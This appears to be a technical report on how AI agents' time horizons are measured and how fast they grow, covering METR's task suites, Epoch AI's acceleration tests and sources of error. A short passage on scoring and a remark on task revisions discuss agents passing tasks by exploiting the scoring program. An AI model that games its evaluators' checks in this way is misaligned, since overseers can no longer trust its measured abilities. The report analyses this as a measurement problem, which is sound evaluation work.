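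A pause in early 2024 probably explains most of the discrepancy. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, GPT-4o reached 9.2 minutes in May 2024, and o1 reached 39 minutes that December. The horizon doubled every 180 days between the November 2023 GPT-4 and o1, close to Greenblatt's figure for 2024, but every 98 days between GPT-4o and o1. A regression that begins with the first record of 2024 leaves out the pause, so it makes progress that year look almost twice as fast. The same calculation from o1 to GPT-5 gives a doubling time of 136 days, which matches Greenblatt's figure for 2025.

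Greenblatt also suggested that o3 might have been a one-time bump, with progress since then closer to the historical rate. The data available at the time fit this well. Between o3 and GPT-5, the horizon rose from 94 to 137 minutes in 113 days, equivalent to a doubling every 208 days. But Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 109 days after GPT-5, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, equivalent to a doubling about every 100 days. Greenblatt had expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. A few months later, Cotra also underestimated the pace of progress by relying on the long-run slope.

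If the pace of improvement changes, an analyst needs results from several more models to distinguish a new trend from one unusually strong release. Until then, a doubling time fitted to a long series will still reflect the old pace. Reporting the doubling time from two or three start dates shows readers that the estimate depends on the start date, but deciding whether the pace has changed requires a formal test.

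### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is the most thorough such test so far. It asks which of several curves, fitted to past results, best predicts later ones, and repeats the exercise on four measures of capability:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index, with a result for GPT-3.5 that extends it back to March 2022.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, from the January 2026 suite.
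- A mathematics index that Epoch AI built from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, practice papers for a US mathematics competition and results from MathArena.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems for which a model must write working code.

To build the last two indexes, Epoch AI used item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

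σ(aⱼ × (θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The form is close to METR's success curve, but Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' answers, while METR takes it from human times.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves. In the formulas, y is the score and t is time in years. For METR's measure, y is already a logarithm, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

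| Curve | Formula | Growth it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Constant pace within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Constant pace with at most one change |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
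| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Pace that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

Because the choice of models and the timing of releases can also affect the result, Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways. One kept only record holders, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a value, either the record as of that day or a point on a straight line between successive records. These daily versions keep a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

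A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI compared how well the curves predicted later data. It used expanding-window cross-validation, which meant fitting each curve to the data up to a cut-off date, measuring its error over the following months, then adding one data point to the fit and repeating. The first cut-off was January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the capabilities index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI computed errors for the next data point and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had chosen the 6-month error beforehand as the main test.

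Finally, Epoch AI checked how sensitive the ranking was to the data by dropping one model at a time or, in the daily versions, a block covering a tenth of the data. It included any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials in the set of best-performing curves. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

On three of the four measures, progress sped up rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On METR's measure, a line two to three times as steep means a doubling time between a half and a third as long. The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data.

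This partly answers Greenblatt's question about a one-time bump. With eight more months of models, Epoch AI found both a jump and a steeper slope. But on each individual measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well as the split, so Epoch AI could not determine the current growth rate. The split also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster at the first cut-off date, in January 2024, could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had come out.

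Unlike the other benchmarks, WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI attributes this to developers not training their models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Alternatively, the data may be too thin to show a change, since they include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, and the first cut-off, in January 2025, came after that era had begun. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence that progress on some abilities did not speed up, but it is still a reason not to assume that progress on all of them did.

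The three measures that agree are also less independent than they look, because all are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. That makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

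The split also does not identify the cause, because over the same few months developers began using more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power on each answer and trained them to write out their reasoning. Kwa and colleagues suggested in 2025 that training models to act as agents might explain the recent speed-up, and that the speed-up could be either the start of a faster trend or a one-time gain from easy improvements. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January 2026 release, takes the second view. It puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026, which is also about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then.

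### Whether the doublings are getting faster

A trend can speed up once and then settle at a new constant rate, or it can keep speeding up. In the second case, no doubling time stays valid for long. The 2026 reanalysis on LessWrong concluded that METR's data are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

It uses an item response model in which a task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes a human, plus a random amount. It estimates all the models' abilities and tasks' difficulties at once, along with a curve for how ability changes over time. For that curve, the author tried a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon, as well as a quadratic, a power law and an S-shaped curve that levels off. All four fit the January 2026 data about equally well, but their forecasts are far apart. The forecasts are given here with 95% credible intervals, which contain the true date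 with 95% probability if the model is right.

| Shape of the trend | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
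| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Among the three curves that keep growing, the expected dates differ by ten months for a one-month horizon and by two and a half years for a 125-year horizon. The 125-year threshold comes from one forecast of when AI could fully automate coding. The choice of curve therefore matters much less for forecasts of the next year or two than for longer ones. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and found that the data had almost no influence on the estimate of that date. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

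With the straight line, the reanalysis gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1). This agrees with METR's 131 days for models from 2023 onwards on the same suite, although the statistical methods are quite different.

METR prefers the exponential because it is simple and has fitted well. In the original study, it needed only two parameters, and linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to 2025 poorly. With 12 frontier models to fit, Kwa and colleagues thought a more flexible curve would be more likely to fit noise than to improve forecasts. A double exponential, for example, includes the plain exponential as a limiting case, so it always fits past data at least as well.

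A METR researcher suggested that most of the reanalysis's alternative curves would fit the older models poorly, and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. The author then added the older models but still could not determine which curve fit best. The extended data had a kink, roughly where the January 2026 data begin, that no single smooth curve followed well.

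That kink helps reconcile the reanalysis with Epoch AI's results. Epoch AI compared models from before and after reasoning models arrived and found a change of pace. The reanalysis mostly covers the period after that change, where a constant doubling time fits as well as an accelerating one. Together, the two analyses support one speed-up around 2024 but don't settle whether another has followed. The kink itself may partly reflect the unit of measurement, if Nguyen and Fithian are right that doubling the time a task takes humans raises its difficulty by different amounts at different task lengths.

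There are theoretical reasons to expect acceleration eventually. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to do everything human experts can, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon, so the trend would have to outpace any exponential at some point before anyone built one. They also expect AI to speed up AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. Greenblatt agreed that acceleration would matter in the long run, but doubted that it would be large before agents could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. One argument was that people need more new skills to go from a week's work to several months' than to go from months to years. Forecasters disagree about the chance of acceleration large enough to double the expected pace before that point, and past horizons cannot settle the question. Greenblatt put the chance at 10% to 15% and reported that Daniel Kokotajlo,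 another forecaster, put it at about 35%.

Growth may instead already be levelling off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons and puts its inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. The fit minimises squared errors in the horizons themselves rather than in their logarithms. A ten-minute error therefore counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, as for a model with a horizon of several hours, so the newest models largely determine the curve. METR objects that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, and that small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. The paper itself calls continued exponential growth plausible.

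Later measurements count against that inflection point. On a curve that is levelling off, each month should add fewer minutes than the last. On METR's January 2026 suite, the record rose by 93 minutes in the 113 days from o3 to GPT-5, by 106 minutes in the next 109 days to Claude Opus 4.5, and by about 400 minutes in the ten weeks after that to Claude Opus 4.6. The size of the last increase is uncertain, because the interval for Opus 4.6 begins at 5.3 hours, which is close to the estimate for Opus 4.5. More measurements on the same suite could not have settled the matter. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few tasks hard enough for the newest models.

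## How tasks, human timings and scoring change the trend

In January 2026 METR revised its task suite and remeasured the time horizons of a number of older models. Because the models were the same, any difference in the trend had to come from the tasks, the testing software or chance.

### METR's first revision

The original suite, TH1, had 170 tasks, and its replacement, TH1.1, has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 of those it kept, giving 26 of them a new human time. Most of the removals and edits dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring programs or tasks that agents could pass by exploiting the scorer. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times under TH1 and TH1.1, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

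| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two series in the first row agree partly because they share early data. METR did not retest any model from before 2023, so both use the original horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and these points strongly influence the slope.

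The second row is more informative, although METR fitted its two trends to slightly different sets of models. An analyst can remove that difference by fitting both trends to the six record-setting models for which METR listed old and new horizons.

| Model | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
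| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On these six models, the doubling time falls from 172 days to 137. This 35-day drop is almost the same as the 34-day difference between METR's published figures, so the choice of models explains very little of the change.

Measured in doublings per month, nearly three quarters of the apparent speed-up comes from lower horizon estimates for the two oldest models, both versions of GPT-4 that were already more than two years old. Updating only those two estimates would have reduced the doubling time to 145 days, while updating only the estimates for the four later models would have reduced it to 161 days.

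At the same time, METR switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran three models on both task suites with both systems, so the effects of the tasks and the software can be separated. The last column below shows the doubling time implied by the horizons of GPT-4o and o3, models released 338 days apart.

| Tasks and software | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Doubling time, GPT-4o to o3 |
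|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, Vivaria | 9.2 minutes | 56 minutes | 94 minutes | 101 days |
| TH1, Inspect | 6.0 minutes | 59 minutes | 78 minutes | 91 days |
| TH1.1, Vivaria | 6 minutes | 56 minutes | 116 minutes | 79 days |
| TH1.1, Inspect | 5 minutes | 57 minutes | 119 minutes | 74 days |

Changing only the tasks shortens the doubling time by 22 days, and changing only the software shortens it by 10 days. On the new tasks, changing the software changes it by five days, which could come from rounding GPT-4o's horizon to a whole minute. This fits METR's view that the tasks and random variation explain most of the changes in individual horizons, and the software only a small share.

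Random variation between runs can apparently change a model's horizon by a third, even on the same tasks. On the TH1 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 minutes with Inspect, a rise of 34%, but METR found no statistically significant difference between the model's task scores on the two systems.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but TH1 and TH1.1 share 155 tasks, so their estimates should agree more closely than that. METR concluded that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that the two suites measure slightly different trends. The drop from 165 to 131 days is therefore not evidence that AI progress sped up between the two publications.

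### Running out of hard tasks

A task suite can measure an agent's time horizon only if it contains enough tasks that the agent fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. The long tasks added in TH1.1 helped at first. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times the estimate on TH1.1.

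Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, more than reversed that improvement. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate. TH1.1 had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. This is saturation, which means a benchmark has too few unsolved tasks left to separate strong systems. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours comes from extending the logistic curve to more than twice the length of the longest task.

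The interval for this one model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is 13 months of progress.

Saturation distorts a trend more when the series is short. Adding Opus 4.6 to the six models above gives a doubling time of 4.3 months on TH1.1. Moving its horizon from the top of its interval to the bottom raises the doubling time only from 3.8 to 4.6 months, because the two versions of GPT-4 constrain the fitted line. Without them, the doubling time is 3.6 months, and the same change in horizon raises it from 2.3 to 4.9 months. (The older horizons predate METR's March correction. With the uncorrected figure of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, the shorter series gives 3.4 months.) Saturation therefore most affects estimates of the recent pace, which are the ones forecasters most want.

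If the frontier time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 12 hours to 16, the point above which METR considers TH1.1 unreliable, in about six weeks. Adding tasks long enough to measure horizons twice as long would keep the suite useful for only another 3.6 months at that rate.

Human timings also become more expensive as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. That may be too low, since METR discards failed attempts and getting two usable timings per task could require almost twice as many attempts. Tasks of 64 hours would double the cost and, at the November pace, keep the suite useful for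 another 3.6 months.

METR had already stopped timing people on most of its long tasks. In TH1.1, only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more have measured human times, and the other 26 have estimates. TH1 had six with measured times.

### The November 2026 suite

Kinniment and colleagues extended the range with TH2, a suite of new, harder tasks, mostly in software, whose answers can still be checked. They used difficulty estimates alongside human baselines. The best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours, well past the point where METR stopped trusting TH1.1, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score automatically.

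A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That is between TH1.1's two recent estimates, 131 days for models from 2023 onwards and 89 days for models from 2024, and within the interval of 107 to 161 days around the first. TH2 is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up again during 2026, but better evidence that the fast pace after 2023 was real. TH1.1 was close to saturated when it produced its last estimates, so its recent slope could have come from a handful of long tasks, but the slope stayed in the same range on the harder suite.

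The 27-hour reading should not be placed on the same line as the older horizons. An analyst who joined it to the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, released in February, would count 1.2 doublings in about nine and a half months, or one every eight months, and might conclude that progress had slowed sharply. Starting instead from the 60 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gives 4.8 doublings in 21 months, or one every 4.4 months. (Both sums assume that the record holder was new in November.)

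The discrepancy probably arises because TH2 gives shorter horizons than TH1.1 for the same model. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months, they would have reached about 75 hours by November counting from Opus 4.6, or about 56 hours counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These projections suggest that TH2's horizons are a third to a half as long as TH1.1's would have been. Some of that gap may be an error in the old estimate for Opus 4.6, since METR's alternative success curves put its horizon as low as eight hours. Either way, combining the two suites into one series makes the gap look like a change in the growth rate, and the error is largest when the series is short. Measuring the same models on both suites would show how large the difference is.

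The same problem affects forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, Cotra guessed the true figure would be more than 100 hours on the kind of software tasks in TH1.1, and expected METR to struggle to write tasks hard enough to measure it. A reading of 27 hours cannot show whether either forecast was right, because it comes from a harder suite.

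How precisely a task is specified also has a large effect on the level of the estimated time horizon. Cotra noted that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra judged that agents seemed to have horizons of more than 100 hours on such extremely well-specified work, when METR's suite gave 12 hours.

### When human times steepen a trend

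The level and slope of the trend both depend on the human times assigned to the tasks. For example, Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib. They used annotators' existing time estimates instead of timing people. The resulting horizons doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

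The SWE-bench annotators estimated how long an issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, while METR's times are for people who are new to it. When METR's contractors worked on some of the SWE-bench issues, they took longer than the annotators had estimated, and the relative error was largest for the easiest issues.

Familiarity with the code can greatly affect how long a task takes. In a small experiment on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code. But if the annotators' time estimates had all been wrong by the same factor, even a large error would have shifted the level of the trend without changing its growth rate.

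An error that is larger for easy tasks does change the slope. Suppose that a newcomer needs 8 minutes for the easy tasks in a suite and 4 hours for the hard ones, and that the best agents' horizon climbs from the first length to the second in 24 months. The number of doublings is

log₂(240/8) = 4.9

which is one every 4.9 months. Now suppose that the annotators recorded the easy tasks at 2 minutes but got the hard ones right. The same climb becomes

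log₂(240/2) = 6.9

doublings, or one every 3.5 months. The agents solved exactly the same tasks on exactly the same dates.

An error like this can easily arise. If a newcomer spends six minutes finding the right part of the code before starting any issue, a 2-minute fix takes 8 minutes and a 4-hour fix takes 4 hours and 6 minutes. The 2-minute and 8-minute tasks may be about equally hard for agents, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for agents is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

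The labels may not explain the whole gap. Over one year, a doubling time of 143 days gives 2.6 doublings, and one of 70 days gives 5.2. The labels could account for the 2.6-doubling difference on their own only if annotators had underestimated easy tasks about six times more severely than hard ones. The contractor experiment shows that errors of that size occur, but not that they differ so much between easy and hard tasks. Kwa and colleagues also used reported SWE-bench scores rather than running every model themselves, so improvements in developers' scaffolds may have contributed to the faster trend.

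### Errors in METR's own human times

METR's human times are uncertain too. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry compared repeated attempts at the same task and found that about 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length. For the estimates METR uses when it has no timings, the factor was four, so a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64.

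Random errors of this kind do not cancel out among the longest tasks in a suite. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those with overestimated times, just as the highest scorers on a noisy exam tend to have been lucky. A strong agent that solves a "20-hour" task may really have solved a 10-hour one, which would make its estimated horizon too long.

Barry estimated the size of the effect using SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds more random error to the human times, refits the success curves many times, and records how the horizons change as the error grows. It then extends that relationship backwards to estimate the horizons with no error. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but this result is very uncertain. Doubling the error in the data sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

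A simpler check counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths cannot alone explain the long horizons.

The SIMEX adjustment made little difference to models older than Opus 4.5. An error that lengthens only the newest models' horizons makes the trend steeper. In the seven-model series used above, applying the adjustment to Opus 4.6 alone lengthens the doubling time from 4.3 months to 4.5. If the two versions of GPT-4 are excluded, the same adjustment lengthens the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.2.

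The most thorough test of the human times is ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026, in which doubling times moved by less than 10% while horizons moved by up to a factor of 2.3. It allowed for uncertainty from small numbers of attempts, from failed attempts and from tasks that no person completed. The factor of 2.3 comes from a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. (Barry's estimate of that difference implies a similar factor, about 2.2.)

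The slope is much more stable than the level because it changes only if models' horizons shift by different proportions. For example, taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. In the worst case for the trend, the oldest model's horizon would rise by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, and the series would gain only log₂(1.47/1.28), or 0.2 of a doubling. The six record holders compared above span 6.5 doublings on TH1.1, so their doubling time would change by about 3%.

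ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data to do so. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the trend is too flat. For example, if the people timed on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those timed on the shortest, using equally skilled people throughout would raise the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 640, while the first GPT-4's would stay at 3.5 minutes. The increase between the two models would then be 7.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would fall from 5.0 months to 4.3. That 13% change is larger than any the reanalysis found.

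This bias would hide progress, whereas the random errors that Barry studied exaggerate it. Nobody has shown which effect is larger. Both matter more when a smaller share of long tasks have measured human times, because experts estimate the rest and may all be wrong in the same direction.

### Scaffold, budget and scoring

The success rates are the other input to a horizon, and they depend on how evaluators run the agent and judge its work. The logistic formula converts a change in success rate into a change in horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks at its old horizon h, and a change in procedure moves that success rate to p. If the change multiplies the agent's odds of success by the same factor at every task length, its new horizon is

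h × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where β is the slope of its success curve. For GPT-5, β is about 0.81. A rise from 50% to 60% lengthens its horizon by a factor of 1.65, and a fall to 40% shortens it by the same factor. Small differences in procedure can therefore have large effects.

**Scaffold.** METR chooses from scaffolds that include general-purpose ones, such as ReAct and Triframe, and the coding tools Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. A scaffold that helps every model equally shifts the level of the trend but not its slope, while one that suits newer models better also steepens the slope. On the TH1 tasks, switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon by 35%, o3's by 17% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 7%. This shortened the doubling time between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 from 113 days to 102. But the horizons of two other models rose, so the switch did not consistently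 favor newer models.

If evaluators test each model with the best scaffold available at the model's release, the trend combines progress in models with progress in scaffolds. That trend is suitable for tracking what agents can do, but it overstates how fast the models themselves are improving.

**Token limit.** METR limits how many tokens (short pieces of text) an agent can process, and checks after the runs whether the model had enough. A tight limit mostly affects long tasks, which only strong agents would otherwise complete, so a fixed limit lowers the newest models' horizons and flattens the trend. If a limit prevented one in five of GPT-5's successes near its horizon, its success rate there would fall from 50% to 40%. Its horizon would shrink by 39%, which is 2.6 months of progress at the November pace.

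Raising the limit for every model would probably change both the level and the slope of the trend, because some agents make better use of a larger budget. Kwa and colleagues classified the causes of failure in samples of failed runs. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating actions that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, and a larger budget would have given it more chances to repeat them. OpenAI's o1 did this in 2 of 32 failures.

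**Pass marks.** A stricter pass mark shortens horizons. It can also flatten the trend if it applies mainly to long tasks. A higher pass mark on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems would turn some of a strong agent's successes into failures, but would hardly affect a model with a four-minute horizon, which already fails those problems. Kwa and colleagues tested whether their pass marks had created the apparent speed-up of 2024 and early 2025. When they used continuous scores instead, o3 still lay above the long-run trend.

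**Cheating the scorer.** METR's estimate of an agent's horizon depends on how it counts runs in which reviewers find that the agent passed by exploiting the scoring program. Suppose GPT-5 makes six attempts at a task near its horizon, with three honest successes, two failures and one cheat. Its success rate is 50% if the cheat counts as a failure, 60% if the evaluators discard the run, and 67% if they count it as a success. If the same shift in odds applied across the suite, a horizon of 137 minutes with cheats counted as failures would become 226 minutes with them discarded and 322 with them counted as successes.

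Counting a run as a failure when the agent cheats is cautious, but it can make the horizon too short, because the agent might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Discarding the run assumes that agents cheat equally often on tasks they could and could not have solved honestly. They may well cheat more when they are stuck, and discarding those runs would then make the horizon too long.

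The choice of rule would mainly affect the level of the trend if all models cheated equally often, but it also affects the slope if newer models cheat more. In the extreme case where the first GPT-4 never cheated and Claude Opus 4.5 cheated at the rate in this example, counting cheats as successes would add 1.2 doublings between them and shorten the apparent doubling time from 5.0 months to 4.2.

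## Whether a doubling means the same for short and long tasks

On METR's chart, a rise in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much of the vertical axis as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and each counts as 3.3 doublings. Whether they are equally large improvements depends on how quickly tasks get harder for agents as they get longer. METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans cuts an agent's odds of success by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that it fails for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes. By their estimates, the rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

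### Two models of difficulty

They started from the version of the logistic curve in which all agents share one slope. Written in terms of log-odds, it is

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − β × log₂ t

where p is the chance that an agent completes a task, t is the task's human time, θ is the agent's ability and β is the shared slope. Their Model 1 replaces log₂ t with a function of it:

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − β × f(log₂ t)

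The function f converts human time into difficulty for agents. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces that can be steep in some places and flat in others but never falls, and the data determine its shape. METR tried monotone splines in March 2026, fitting a separate one for each agent, and they predicted no better than the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably because the splines were separate. A shared spline uses the results of all 26 systems.

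Model 2 is an item response model, which gives each task its own difficulty b:

b = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The last two terms are random amounts that average zero. They let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and let related tasks be unusually hard or easy together, so the model doesn't need METR's square-root weighting of task families. To predict success at a given task length, the model averages over the spread of difficulties at that length.

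Model 2 also includes a correlation between an agent's repeated runs on the same task, because they tend to agree. In METR's data, the runs all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they were independent, as the logistic fit assumes. Including the correlation gives extra runs on the same task less influence.

### The flat stretch

In both models, difficulty barely rises for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it is close to linear in the log of human time. An agent that completes half of the 3-minute tasks in METR's suite should therefore complete nearly half of the 25-minute ones.

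A flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so the important test is how well it predicts new data. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results for the fifth. Two of their four scores measure the error in the predicted probabilities, and the other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The 50% score gives equal penalties for a failure on a task shorter than the agent's horizon and a success on a longer one. The 80% score penalizes those failures four times as heavily as the successes. Both models had better point estimates than the logistic baseline in all twelve comparisons, which combined the four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks.

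Much of the improvement came from six GPT-4-generation systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. GPT-4o, which METR puts at about 5 minutes, is in this range. The horizons of these six systems also change the most, some by enough to fall outside METR's 95% intervals. If the success curve is nearly flat where it crosses 50%, raising or lowering it slightly moves the crossing a long way. For the strongest systems, the three methods give nearly the same curve, so the flat stretch barely affects estimates for recent models. The evidence is stronger for the systems taken together than for any one of them, because most single-system comparisons are too noisy to show a clear improvement.

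The flat stretch may come from how METR assembled the suite. The tasks that take under half a minute have a single step, while the HCAST tasks start at about a minute and require an agent to use tools over several steps. If agents of the GPT-4 generation struggled mainly with using tools at all, a 3-minute HCAST task would have been almost as hard for them as a 20-minute one. If so, a suite with different short tasks might have its flat stretch elsewhere, or have none.

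### Predictiveness and comparability

A precise estimate of a time horizon can still be a poor measure of what readers take it to mean. Statisticians call this a question of construct validity. Nguyen and Fithian list several conditions for construct validity, including that the tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing for every task. They assume those conditions hold and test two others.

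Predictiveness means that human time predicts success in the range of task lengths under discussion, and comparability means that the same ratio between two horizons represents the same gain at different lengths. The table illustrates both with four hypothetical agents. The figures for A and B are invented to show a flat stretch, and those for C and D follow from the slope of GPT-5's success curve (0.81).

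| Agent | Horizon | Success on the shorter tasks | Success on the longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 minutes | 50% of 4-minute tasks | 46% of 15-minute tasks |
| B | 15 minutes | 54% of 4-minute tasks | 50% of 15-minute tasks |
| C | 1 hour | 50% of 1-hour tasks | 25% of 3¾-hour tasks |
| D | 3¾ hours | 75% of 1-hour tasks | 50% of 3¾-hour tasks |

B's horizon is nearly four times as long as A's, but B does only four percentage points better at either length. In this example, human time barely predicts success between 4 and 15 minutes, so the longer horizon misleadingly suggests a large improvement. D's horizon exceeds C's by the same ratio, so the two gaps would look identical on METR's chart, but D does 25 points better than C.

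Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots for checking real data. One shows each task's human time against its estimated difficulty, with both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A line with a slope of 0.71 on this plot marks where human time accounts for half the variation in difficulty (0.71² is about 0.5). METR's suite does well by this standard overall, but poorly for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

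The other plot shows how the predicted chance of success has risen with newer systems at each of seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If human time helps predict success, the seven lines are well separated. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together, so whether a task takes a person 4 minutes or 15 does little to predict which systems can do it. In other kinds of work, the link between human time and difficulty for agents can be weak over a wider range. In the computer-use benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), 44% of the tasks that take a skilled user less than half an hour are hard for agents.

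### How a flat stretch changes a doubling time

Suppose that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where it adds a quarter of a unit. These numbers are invented, and the real curve is less regular. Suppose also that the best agents steadily gain one unit of ability every four months.

| Month | Ability gained | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
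| 0 | 0 | 1 minute |
| 4 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 2 | 32 minutes |
| 12 | 3 | 64 minutes |
| 16 | 4 | 128 minutes |
| 20 | 5 | 256 minutes |

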